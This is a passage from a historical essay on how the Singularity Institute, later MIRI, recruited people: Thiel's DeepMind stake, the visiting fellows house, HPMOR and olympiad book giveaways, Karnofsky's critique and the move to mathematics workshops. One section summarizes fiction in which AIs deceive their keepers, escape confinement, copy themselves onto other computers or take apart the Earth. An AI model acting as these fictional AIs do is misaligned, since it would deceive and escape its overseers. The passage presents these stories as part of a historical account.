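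It is less clear what DeepMind would have done without Thiel. He supplied 70% of the first £2 million, and Mallaby apparently thought DeepMind was unlikely to raise that much from London investors in 2010. Thiel liked the company partly because hardly anyone else was making that bet. By late 2012 he refused to invest more, on the grounds that AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Little more than a year later, Google bought DeepMind for $600 million after Facebook had offered more. DeepMind or something like it would probably have found money eventually, because its founders were determined and the field was about to become fashionable. But it might have started a year or two later, with fewer people, and perhaps missed the researchers it hired before the large companies began competing for them.

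This was an awkward success for the Singularity Institute. Thiel's stake was worth about $2.2 million at the exchange rate of the time, almost nine times the $250,000 he gave the institute in the year before Karnofsky's interview. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the stake was an investment, one that earned early investors a return of 5,000%, according to Hodson. Still, the largest sum traceable to the Summits went to people who wanted to build AGI, and critics later argued that such contacts hastened the technology the institute feared.

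### A house in Santa Clara

The institute's other program was much smaller. It took summer interns in 2008. The next summer, 15 LessWrong readers moved into a large house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects that might reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). On December 1, 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited others to join at any time of year. The institute would cover room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but would not pay a salary.

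Salamon wanted people who could get things done, seriously tried to be rational and were passionate about existential risk. It was a bonus if they were brilliant at mathematics or philosophy, had management experience or a legal background, could design websites, or differed from the typical LessWrong reader. She complained that brilliant people had failed to get in touch because they thought they weren't good enough, and wrote that "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." Applicants sent an email explaining why they were interested and what they could do.

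Salamon's institute had caused some of the timidity. In comments on the LessWrong version of the call, several readers blamed a document from about 2002 in which Yudkowsky had warned would-be Friendly AI programmers that even the best on the planet might not be good enough. They had concluded that the institute wanted only geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky replied that the document described the final programming team, not everyone who might work for the institute. He added that Salamon and the people around Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, could work with a much wider range of people than he could. He said that mentioning the International Math Olympiad would help applicants who wrote to him.

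Salamon's approach quickly drew emails from at least nineteen applicants. In May 2010 she advertised again in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, this time for stays of a week to three months. She called the institute's work the world's most important task, the kind of claim Yudkowsky had advised against a year earlier, and a commenter promptly demanded that she defend it. Another commenter, who had taught high school students, questioned her interest in winners of math competitions, saying that many of them attempted only problems they were confident they could solve.

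Fellows did whatever work the institute needed. Some wrote about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which the institute hoped to use to prove that an AI would keep its goals. Others worked on a website, The Uncertain Future, where visitors could enter their own probabilities for events and see what these implied about the arrival of AI. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks in the summer of 2009 working on that site and the Summit's, and on papers with the institute's researchers. In 2010, one fellow taught someone to program in C, helped with a grant application and drafted a paper on how measures stop working once an AI starts optimizing for them.

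Kaj Sotala, who arrived in April 2010, had the unusual job of sitting with Yudkowsky while he wrote his book on rationality. Yudkowsky was struggling without the constant feedback he had got from blogging, and wondered whether he would write more with someone watching. Sotala sat with him one Wednesday, when Yudkowsky broke his daily record for words written, and returned that Friday.

By the end of 2009 the program's fellows and the institute's staff had presented several papers at conferences on computing and philosophy, and Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, had written a mathematical paper on when an idealized AI's calculation of expected utility gives a definite answer. But the fellows' enthusiasm and free board could not replace years of training. One of the institute's researchers later conceded that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people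 to finish its planned papers, through the fellowship or otherwise.

Some fellows stayed involved after the program. De Blanc was a research fellow at the institute by February 2011, and Sotala went on to publish research on AI risk. Another participant from 2009 returned as a volunteer to write academic papers. The Swedish developer moved to the Bay Area for a programming job, planning to donate part of his salary and help with projects. These are only a few cases, and people who praise a program in public are likely to be those it suited. They had all been interested enough in the subject to apply, so the fellowship probably did more to turn interested people into colleagues than to persuade anyone that AI was dangerous.

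Readers disagreed about where the institute should recruit. One asked why it recruited from LessWrong, "a predominantly amateur talent pool", when it could approach people at Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky had said that writing up his mathematics for publication mattered less to him than the rationality book. A commenter answered that good technical papers would be more likely to attract the one-in-a-million people he wanted, and would give donors who couldn't judge the work themselves some evidence to rely on. The commenter had a point, because outstanding mathematicians often choose problems by reading about them, and the institute was asking them to move into a house to learn about this one.

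By early 2011 the program was also becoming less focused on AI. *Call for Volunteers*, another LessWrong post, asked for people who could teach the fellows skills such as yoga and the Alexander technique, a method of improving posture and movement. Jasen Murray, who ran the program by then, told Karnofsky that it would end in March and that a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow in June.

### A large audience or weeks of contact

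In February 2011 the fellowship cost about $15,000 a month, so the $110,000 spent on the first Summit would have paid for roughly seven months of it. By then the difference in cost hardly mattered, because the Summit made a little money and the staff said that the fellowship had "almost paid for itself" through donations. The fellowship was limited more by the time of a few people. Salamon could answer only so many emails and live with only so many guests, whereas a Summit speaker could address a larger audience without spending more time.

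The two programs also depended on each other. Fellows helped to run the 2010 Summit, and Salamon's advertisement that May sent applicants to videos of earlier Summits to learn about the institute. A conference can reach people, including the rich, who would never read a million words on a blog. It is poorly suited to the later steps, because two days of lectures leave little time to examine an argument and none to learn the mathematics. In the house, fellows could spend weeks arguing with the people who worked at the institute. According to the Swedish developer, new arrivals did not have to share the institute's beliefs and could expect to discuss any disagreement as thoroughly as they wished.

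One of the people who replied to Salamon's call was an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school. They had read many of the essays and watched many of the videos, but had thought existential risk was something academics played with, and had never realized that anyone was working on it. They asked which skills would make them useful in a few years. Salamon recommended first learning to weigh evidence fairly, because a bad thinker who acts on big conclusions can make things worse. After that, she recommended mathematics, physics, programming or philosophy. But she told them to email her rather than rely on general advice.

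## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality and other fiction, from 2010

In February 2010, around the time he was struggling with his book on rationality, Yudkowsky began posting a Harry Potter novel on FanFiction.net, a site where fans publish stories about other authors' characters. He finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) in March 2015, after 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. People read it for fun, even though it takes about 44 hours at 250 words a minute, slightly longer than the collected Sequences.

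In J. K. Rowling's books, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who treat him badly. In Yudkowsky's version, his aunt has married an Oxford professor, who brings Harry up on science. When Harry learns that magic exists, he goes to Hogwarts, the school for wizards, planning to run experiments to find out how magic works.

### An experiment on wizard blood

One of these experiments involves Draco Malfoy, whose family despises Muggles (people without magic) and the wizards born to them. Draco has some evidence for his view, since wizards can no longer cast many of their ancestors' spells, and he assumes that marrying Muggles has weakened their blood. Harry asks what else could explain the decline. Magic itself might be fading, for example, or wizards might have forgotten how to cast the old spells.

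Harry then asks what they should expect to see under each explanation. If magic were fading, even beginners' spells should have become harder, but the boys learn that students centuries ago started with much the same spells as students do now. To test Draco's theory, they look at Squibs, who come from magical families but cannot cast spells. Suppose magic depends on a single gene, and that a wizard has two magical copies of it, a Squib one and a Muggle none. Each parent passes on one copy at random, so the chance that two Squibs have a wizard child is

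1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

If magic required two such genes, and each parent carried one magical copy of both, the chance of a magical child would fall to 1/16. With five genes it would be about one in a thousand. If magic were diluted like ink in water, as Draco believes, two people with almost none should hardly ever have a fully magical child. The boys collect cases and find that about a quarter of the children are wizards, as expected if magic depends on a single gene. So a person either has magic or doesn't, and a witch with Muggle parents has as much of it as Draco.

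Draco is furious, and he attacks Harry. The essays had already taught the rule that Harry uses here, which is that an observation can only help someone choose between two theories if the theories predict different things. The story adds a character who follows the rule and loses a belief that his family and friends expect him to hold. (Harry had a good idea of how the experiment would come out and had set it up to change Draco's mind.)

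A novel can't test anything. Yudkowsky decided how many of the children would be wizards, so a reader can finish the chapter feeling like a scientist without having done any science. Even hostile readers saw some skill in how he built the puzzles. The blogger su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, gave the book 1.5 stars out of 5 but praised several clever changes to Rowling's world, including a magical ban on writing down powerful spells, which would explain how wizards lost them.

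Near the end of the story, Yudkowsky left Harry at the mercy of the villain, Voldemort, and a circle of armed followers, and gave readers 60 hours to think of a way out. If they failed, he would post a shorter and sadder ending. They succeeded, and he posted the longer one.

### From the story to the institute

HPMOR contains very little about AI. Its clearest reference is a joke about the inscription on Rowling's magic mirror, which reads backwards as "I show not your face but your heart's desire". In Yudkowsky's version, the last words become "your coherent extrapolated volition". He coined that term in 2004 for what a Friendly AI should aim at, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Only someone who already knew his work on AI would get the joke.

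The moral attitude of the story probably matters more for recruitment. Harry wants to end death, and he tells his friend Hermione that it isn't enough to report a problem to a teacher. Someone who takes what he calls "heroic responsibility" has to make sure the problem is solved, whoever was supposed to solve it. An essay can recommend this attitude, but a reader of HPMOR spends 44 hours with a likable character who has it. Mikhail Samin, who organized the Russian printing of the book, thinks it gives gifted students some intuitions about AI, but that its main effect is to give them altruistic values and get them to act.

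Readers still had to find out that there was a problem to work on. Yudkowsky published the story under the username "Less Wrong", so anyone who looked up the author would find the community site. His preface, reproduced on Fanlore's page on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, sent readers to a separate website for email alerts, free e-books and his current author's notes. In the notes he discussed new chapters, the Singularity Institute's needs, and workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the institute's rationality training in 2012. CFAR put the novel on its reading list. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, told its readers that they could read the story online and, if they enjoyed it, donate to MIRI.

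Serial publication also helped, because readers waiting for the next chapter had a reason to keep checking the notes and arguing about the plot with each other for five years. When the last chapter appeared, fans held parties in many cities, where some of them met the rationalist community in person for the first time.

### Whether Yudkowsky wrote it to recruit

404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* claims that Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR "explicitly as a recruiting tool". The reporter cites no source for this and admits to not having read the book. Later, the reporter gives a different purpose, exposing people to "rational thinking".

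Yudkowsky said that the plot came to him unprompted while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. His stated aim for the novel was to spread the reasoning skills he taught on LessWrong. In a 2025 interview, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, he discussed, among other things, how he had tried to make every character impressive and why magic in his version has the limits it does. The introduction included a notice to fans that his nonfiction book about the danger from AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was coming out that September, so the novel's audience was still useful to his cause ten years after the last chapter.

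Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on LessWrong's "not-so-hidden agenda" makes it hard to separate teaching from recruitment. A popular novel that teaches rationality fits that agenda, even if he started it because he had an idea he liked. The author's notes show that he was willing to direct readers toward the cause once he had an audience. So there is fairly good evidence that the novel was a recruiting tool, but not that it was explicitly one.

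### Stories about AI and alien values

Other stories from the same circle deal with the argument itself. Yudkowsky published two of them on Overcoming Bias before he began HPMOR.

In Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" (2008), the stars begin to blink in a pattern. Over many generations, a world of very clever people works out that their universe is a simulation and that the beings who run it think far more slowly than they do. They deduce the physics of the outside world from a few pictures and hide how much they understand. Eventually they trick one of the beings into mixing chemicals that let them act in the outside world. The humans are in the position of an AI confined to a computer, and the reader wants them to escape. An essay can claim that a fast thinker could learn a great deal from very little data and outwit its keepers, but the story lets the reader follow the plan from the prisoners'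 side, where the keepers' precautions look feeble. The story's weak point is that Yudkowsky chose the speed difference, and a real AI might have much less time to think between one human action and the next.

Yudkowsky began "Three Worlds Collide" in January 2009, the day after he posted *Value Is Fragile*. A human spaceship meets a species that eats most of its own conscious children and considers this the core of morality. It then meets a more powerful species that wants to abolish all suffering and offers to alter the other two so that all three can agree. This second species is the kinder one, but also the greater threat. Yudkowsky wrote one ending in which humans accept the change and another in which they blow up an inhabited star system to prevent it. The story has hardly any AI, but readers have to consider what to do about beings whose goals are very different from ours.

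"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about a game company's AI whose goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI does try to make people happy. It persuades them one by one to upload their minds into a cartoon world, and it takes apart the Earth, and later other planets, for raw material. Most of the people it uploads are delighted, and readers have argued ever since about whether the ending is a disaster. The story shows better than an essay can why such an outcome might appeal to people. The misdialed phone number in *Value Is Fragile* is an obvious failure, but a reader of this story can feel tempted by the world the AI offers.

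In 2022 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen published "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", a story about an AI system in an ordinary training run at a large technology company. The system comes across old writing about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, starts to model itself on that AI, and then copies itself onto other computers. Branwen linked many of the technical details to real machine learning papers. An engineer reading the story in 2022 would have recognized most of the technology, whereas readers of the 2008 story had to imagine technology that didn't exist yet. Branwen's story is closer to direct recruitment than the others because people who build such systems can judge whether the steps are realistic.

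All four stories have a problem that Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2007. People tend to treat fictional events as evidence, although an author can make anything happen. Each added detail may make a story more convincing, but it also makes the story less likely to come true, because all the details would have to happen. Detail can also put readers off, as Scott Alexander argued in his September 2025 *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's scenario, an AI steals cryptocurrency, recruits people who think it is their boyfriend and releases a virus that causes cancer. Alexander thought the plot was needlessly dramatic, because every twist gave readers another chance to decide the whole thing sounded crazy. He preferred scenarios in which events seem almost boring, like "AI 2027", which he had worked on.

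### Readers who credit the novel

Sonia Joseph, who became an AI researcher, first read HPMOR at 14. She told Bloomberg Businessweek, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, that she loved it and read it four times in her teens. She felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts, and said the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders". When she looked for more by the same author, she found his writing about AI. The fiction was intended to lead readers to AI risk indirectly in this way, though an ambitious teenager who liked science could have come across the subject some other way in the following years.

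In the same review, Alexander recalls that he and many others gently suggested to Yudkowsky that fan fiction might be a poor use of time for almost the only person working full-time on AI safety. He now thinks they were spectacularly wrong. He says that hundreds of thousands of people read the story, and that it captured a substantial percentage of the world's smartest science and engineering undergraduates. He says he still meets MIT students working on AI safety who credit an advisor in public but admit in private that "it was the fanfic".

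If Alexander is right, asking people in public why they joined the field would undercount the people HPMOR recruited, because some are embarrassed to name it. But his account is weak evidence, because he is one of the best-known writers in the rationalist community and the students who seek him out are unusually likely to have read its most popular novel. He also doesn't say how many students he means. He is partly joking, and he exaggerates a little. He lists Vice among the outlets that gave HPMOR lavish reviews, but Vice's *Could a Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author Be Spearheading the New Dianetics?* compares it to the book that gave rise to Scientology.

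He also estimates that HPMOR "probably bought Eliezer a few billion dollars in free labor", if the recruits' time is valued at what AI companies pay. At an invented rate of $10 million a year, $3 billion would buy 300 years of work, or 60 people for five years each. Sixty people could conceivably have entered the field after reading the book. The price is more doubtful, because companies pay such salaries to people who make their products more powerful, and that is a poor measure of the value of safety research. It is also doubtful that the book deserves credit for all 60, since some might have joined anyway.

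Some readers did not become safety researchers. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, followed the serial as it came out and reread it in 2022. Yudkowsky gave him a cameo as a Quidditch player who falls off his broomstick. Shear put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%, but he had made his career as an entrepreneur. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says the story also inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the center of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and the activist known as Ziz, the leader of what the magazine calls an extremist cult. So many people read the novel that it would be unfair to blame it for either of them, or to give it full credit for every reader who became a researcher.

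The story also put some people off for reasons unrelated to AI. In the LessWrong thread *Author's Note 119*, one reader who otherwise thought the book was "pretty awesome" complained about a passage they took to mean that anyone who opposed open borders was as bad as Voldemort. They couldn't see why Yudkowsky had needlessly antagonized readers.

### The 2019 grant for olympiad contestants

If the book brings talented people into the field, giving it to talented people should be a cheap way to recruit. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, recommended paying $28,000 for copies. Mikhail Yagudin planned to give them to contestants at two competitions for high school students, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St. Petersburg. The organizers had agreed to hand them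 out as prizes to about 650 people.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the recommendation, based it on three questions: how HPMOR affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are the right readers, and whether the team could do the job. On the first, he cited his observation that many leading people in the community had joined it through the book. On the second, he argued that contestants are very intelligent and haven't yet made the choices that determine their careers. He said the third was the weakest part of the case because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of the team.

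Habryka's second point has good support. Economists who studied science olympiads found that roughly one in 50 IMO gold medalists later won a major science prize, 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates. His first point is much weaker, because he looked only at readers who had joined.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum concentrated on this gap. One accepted that the books might do some good, but pointed out that the fund promised donors the most effective use of their money, and saw no evidence that free copies of a fan novel were the best way to interest young mathematicians in the long-term future. Habryka's side answered that olympiad students already had a follow-up network, including SPARC, a summer program on reasoning for mathematically gifted teenagers. They also argued that funders should be willing to try odd-looking ideas early.

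The cost was about $43 per contestant. In the same round, the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student already doing alignment research. To match that grant, the books would have had to lead about one contestant in 650 to do a similar amount of useful research that they would not have done otherwise. That target is low enough that a reasonable person could favor the book grant. But the fund could check Turner's work within a year or two, whereas most of the contestants were years away from starting a career.

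According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a private donor gave the money before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, had reached a decision. 404 Media later reported that the money had come from the fund. The 2020 IMO took place online because of the pandemic, so the organizers could not hand out books there as planned.

Alexander later declined to fund copies of HPMOR for students in Bangalore, though he thought a surprising number of people found the community through it. Scene Wiki's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an index of his blog, quotes his reason: the last time somebody had tried this, many people had been angry that charity money was paying for fan fiction, and "I hate when people get angry at me".

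### The Russian giveaway

Samin funded the larger giveaway through crowdfunding, not effective altruist grants. He ran a campaign to print HPMOR in Russian, which he describes as the most successful crowdfunding campaign in Russia's history, and printed 21,000 three-volume copies. *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*, a translated announcement on prog.world, says the campaign raised 11 million rubles and that the organizers had promised free sets to students who won olympiads. About 11,000 copies went to the campaign's backers.

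Samin began sending copies of HPMOR to olympiad winners in December 2022. He sent them only to students who asked, often after they had seen endorsements from well-known science writers, and some had already read the story. Many also asked for a nonfiction book about existential risk or AI. He originally planned that students would read the novel, share it with friends and absorb some of its values. Emails would then introduce them to career advice and to particular problems, including AI. He had meant to have a career guide translated first and send it with the novel, but he hurried to get the copies out because he feared that a new Russian law restricting books that mention LGBTQ people might apply to HPMOR.

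Samin reported in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that by January 2025 he had contact details for about 1,500 current and former students who had received the books. More than 60 of them had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Almost nobody had followed up with the students. Some who were still in high school had received an email about the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, and a couple had become fellows. Samin said he had no time to do more and asked for a Russian-speaking volunteer to contact the most promising people and explain the risk from AI.

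One commenter said the idea "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether effective altruism was supposed to find valuable people or valuable projects. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about an important problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it. His answer is reasonable for adults, and the students had requested the books. But some of the recipients were still in school, and asking for a novel is different from asking to hear about a career. A recruiter could avoid most of the objection by telling them plainly why he was writing.

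Two IMO medalists who joined the discussion disagreed about the book. One had entered AI safety partly because of HPMOR ten years earlier and thought the plan was extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in giving the story to potential alignment researchers and doubted that medalists were such a useful audience. Samin claimed that nearly everyone of Russian origin working on AI safety had come in through HPMOR, but he called this anecdotal, and he is more likely than most people to meet those who did.

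*What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?*, which he posted on LessWrong on May 1, 2026, reports that more than half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn his data into a web page, and warned that the page might contain mistakes in details other than the data. The post gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate, so the result is hard to interpret. If 150 of 1,500 recipients had replied, for example, and 80 of them had given the top score, only about 5% of recipients would have rated the books 10 out of 10. People who loved the books are also more likely to answer a question about them than people who stopped reading early.

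Even a perfect response rate would only show that olympiad winners like the novel. Liking it covers at most the first two of the five steps toward becoming a researcher. A student can give HPMOR the top score and then go into finance or build more powerful AI systems, and the ratings don't distinguish these readers from future safety researchers. A more useful survey would cover what the students are working on now, whether they had considered AI safety before they read the book, and what changed their minds.

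The effect of the book itself would be harder to measure. Samin could have sent it at first to a random half of the students who asked for a copy, then compared the two groups' careers several years later. Some of the other half would have read it online, which would make any difference look smaller. He could still run a similar test of the follow-up by inviting a random half of his contacts to an introductory course on AI safety. In May 2026 he had 5,500 copies left and was still asking LessWrong's readers for ideas about what to do with the students.

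## MIRI turns from outreach to mathematics, 2012 to 2014

By 2012 the Singularity Institute had produced many essays, a yearly conference and a popular novel, but very little research. On May 11, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) told LessWrong readers that they would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding their money than by giving it. Within a year the institute had sold the conference, handed its rationality training to another organization and changed its name. Some of these changes had begun before he wrote, so he was not responsible for all of them, but his post described the problem better than anyone inside the institute had.

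### Karnofsky's critique and the replies

In 2011 Karnofsky agreed that AI was dangerous but doubted the team and its approach. By 2012 he also doubted much of the argument. He explained that the argument had always seemed to skip important steps, but that for a long time he had blamed his own limited understanding.

In one of his objections, Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do with it. An agent works out the best action and then carries it out. He thought an AGI could work as a tool, which would be much safer, and complained that the institute had barely discussed the possibility. If he was right, the institute was recruiting people to design goals for a kind of machine that nobody needed to build. A system administrator objected that once his own programs answered a question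 reliably, he usually let them act by themselves so that he no longer had to deal with them.

Karnofsky also objected to the institute's outreach. The institute said it wanted to develop the theory of Friendly AI, but its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was writing books for the general public. Karnofsky thought none of this advanced the theory or reached "the sort of people most likely to be crucial for building AGI".

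He anticipated the reply that better reasoning would eventually bring the institute more support. In that case, he wrote, the institute had to show that its own views came from unusually good reasoning. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he compared them to pleasant essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't prove that the author could play. He was still waiting for the outside achievements he had asked for in 2011. He also suspected that the institute's supporters blamed the reasoning of people who rejected its arguments, and that the institute was too selective about whom it hired and listened to. Recruiting through essays could make that worse, because the people who stay are the ones who already like how the author thinks.

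Karnofsky also faulted the institute's record. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and he considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls. The famous speakers at the Summits did not reassure him, because he had watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak there and his impression was that both disagreed with the institute about AI.

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and conceded most of this. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisors, most told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organization himself and had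 kept hoping someone else would.

Another commenter said the institute had given its visiting fellows points for LessWrong votes and conference papers, but none for improving the organization. When this commenter offered to help the institute directly, someone told them they were "too competent" and should start another business. The points system would have encouraged fellows to write popular posts, so Karnofsky's complaint about staff time was probably fair.

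In July, Muehlhauser answered the complaint about outreach at more length. He said that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a community of capable, altruistic people large enough to include some outstanding mathematicians. Neither had existed until recently, so the institute had built a movement first. He credited the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the singularity.

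One reader of *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* asked how donors could know they weren't "merely funding a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress". Another answered that for this institute, persuading people was progress, since it wanted to stop them from building something dangerous. The first objected that nobody likely to build an AI soon seemed to have changed course. The best counterexample anyone offered was Moshe Looks, who worked on AGI at Google and, according to Muehlhauser, now took safety seriously and supported the institute. Yudkowsky said that people who doubted his ability to find good mathematical problems should probably give to CFAR instead. (This would not have comforted anyone who was tired of paying for rationality training.)

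Karnofsky was not persuaded. He thought a broad mission such as building a community called for a more impressive organization than a narrow one did, because it gives donors few specific results to check. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. The institute's own leaders thought this argument was invalid. If the supporters he met were representative, the institute's years of teaching people to reason had attracted many who relied on that argument.

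### What mathematicians said they wanted

While the institute was reconsidering its strategy, Muehlhauser asked very strong mathematicians on LessWrong to get in touch. His examples included Putnam fellows (the highest scorers in a North American contest for undergraduates) and people with top scores at the IMO. He wanted to know what the institute would need in order to recruit young people like them.

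The two most common answers were earlier technical results and "one or two cool people already on the team". Most respondents didn't care about peer review. Muehlhauser concluded that respondents wanted evidence that the problems could be solved and that the institute could solve them. He didn't say how many people had answered, and he warned that people are often wrong about their own motives.

The answers counted against relying on essays and conferences, which are good at convincing people that a problem matters. The respondents wanted to know whether they could make progress on it and who they would work with, and more essays about bias would not have told them. They had also found the question on LessWrong, so they were probably friendlier to the essays than most mathematicians. Still, Muehlhauser had asked what the institute should have, so respondents might not have thought to mention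 the blog post that first interested them.

Both answers describe a problem that is worst at the beginning, because it takes good researchers to produce the results that attract others. The institute's secrecy had made it harder. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* wrote that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI. The institute's staff had given Karnofsky a similar reason for not pursuing patents. MIRI later claimed that, counting his unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than the whole organization made in 2013. If so, the institute had some of the technical results that mathematicians were asking for, but had not shown them to anyone who might have joined because of them.

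### SPARC and the olympiad medalists

Muehlhauser set out his recruiting plans in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* in June 2012. He argued that Friendly AI would require new mathematics and that young people were the best prospects. They were more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and, he thought, better at inventing mathematics. He called HPMOR one of the best tools for reaching them because a surprisingly large proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, though he gave no figure.

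The most developed plan was the SPARC summer program for gifted teenagers, which would cost roughly $30,000. It ran from August 6 to 13 that year, and the organizers mailed invitations directly to many of the students they wanted. They planned no classes on existential risk but hoped the program would draw students toward effective altruism. SPARC was still indirect recruitment, but it found people with the ability first and left the argument about AI for later, whereas the essays had started with the argument.

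Readers asked whether the world needed another camp. One listed seven well-known summer programs, mostly in mathematics, and found that SPARC's dates clashed with three of them. Another thought it might be better to leave the mathematics to the older camps, which had more money and experience, and approach some of their students a few years later. Muehlhauser replied that those camps didn't teach what SPARC taught and didn't put students in contact with the institute.

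He also wanted to publish a list of open problems in Friendly AI, so that people who didn't believe in AI risk would at least see interesting mathematics. This proposal came closest to what the mathematicians had asked for.

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser described the "superhero mathematicians" he ultimately hoped to hire. They would need mathematical ability at about the level of an IMO medalist. They would also have to be rational, altruistic, hard-working and trustworthy, and so committed to reducing AI risk that a hedge fund couldn't hire them away after they had learned dangerous information. He admitted that there might be almost no such people, so the institute would have to create some. Since mathematical ability seemed the hardest quality to teach, the institute would start with people who already had it, train them in rationality and AI risk, choose the most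 committed and try them out for three months.

One reader, a medalist at an international science olympiad, asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The reader didn't think winning the medal had required serious skill, and two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". An IMO gold medalist added that he had hardly used his mathematics since university, so in his case the medal was probably not a good predictor.

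Muehlhauser asked whether anyone knew a better measure of raw mathematical ability than olympiads, the Putnam or a top SAT score at an early age. Someone suggested original research. Another reader replied that few teenagers get the chance to do any, and when they do, it is hard to tell how much of the work depended on an advisor who chose the problem and guided them. Contests give everyone the same questions, but they test whether a person can solve, in a few hours, a problem that somebody else has already stated and solved. The institute also needed people who could work out what the problem was, and one commenter worried about a team with a single philosophical thinker and nobody able to catch his mistakes.

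The most useful comment seems to have come from Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medalist who was already a research associate of the institute and knew how SPARC chose its students. He defended contests as an early sign of general ability with few false positives, and said SPARC had used them heavily. But he added that most people at that level don't have medals, and called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist" who would have missed out if things had gone slightly differently. A recruiter who insisted on a medal could easily have missed him, and five months later he helped produce the institute's best technical result up to then.

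### Selling the Summit

Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology, approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011. In mid-2012 the institute decided to negotiate, and the deal closed that December. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. Most of the money went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. CFAR took over rationality training, and by January 2013 it was a separate charity with its own funds and Anna Salamon as its director.

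The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". In it, Muehlhauser wrote that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough supporters that qualified researchers were now available, if the institute could afford them. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate in June that almost nobody on Earth might qualify. He was also asking for donations, which gave him a reason not to say that there might be nobody to hire.

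MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* gave a better reason to think the earlier years had been useful. It credited Michael Vassar, the former president, with starting a community in New York in 2006 and 2007. Several early members, including Carl Shulman, later joined the staff. The visiting fellows program had done much the same around San Francisco. In both places, the institute found future staff among people who met regularly in person, which blog readers could do only at meetups.

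In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) planned less public outreach because it doubted that more would achieve much, and thought that Oxford and Cambridge, where new efforts were under way, could do it with a prestige MIRI couldn't match. Most of its research would now be mathematics. MIRI thought few people knew enough to do good work on AI strategy, and that academics were often put off by how many disputed assumptions such work needed. But it thought a mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's fears. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

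Muehlhauser preferred testing different groups of researchers at workshops to hiring many people immediately. Each workshop cost about $5,000, so MIRI could have held 22 for the cost of the first Summit.

### The workshops and their recruits

The result that Gowers saw came from a workshop in Berkeley from November 11 to 17, 2012. Only four people took part: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on and off since 2007, and Barasz was a mathematician who worked at Google.

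The group was looking for a way around a theorem, published by Alfred Tarski in the 1930s, that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could write the sentence "this sentence is not true" in it, which would be true exactly when it wasn't. The group tried replacing truth with probability. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1/2", and let P be a way of assigning probabilities to sentences such that, whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does.

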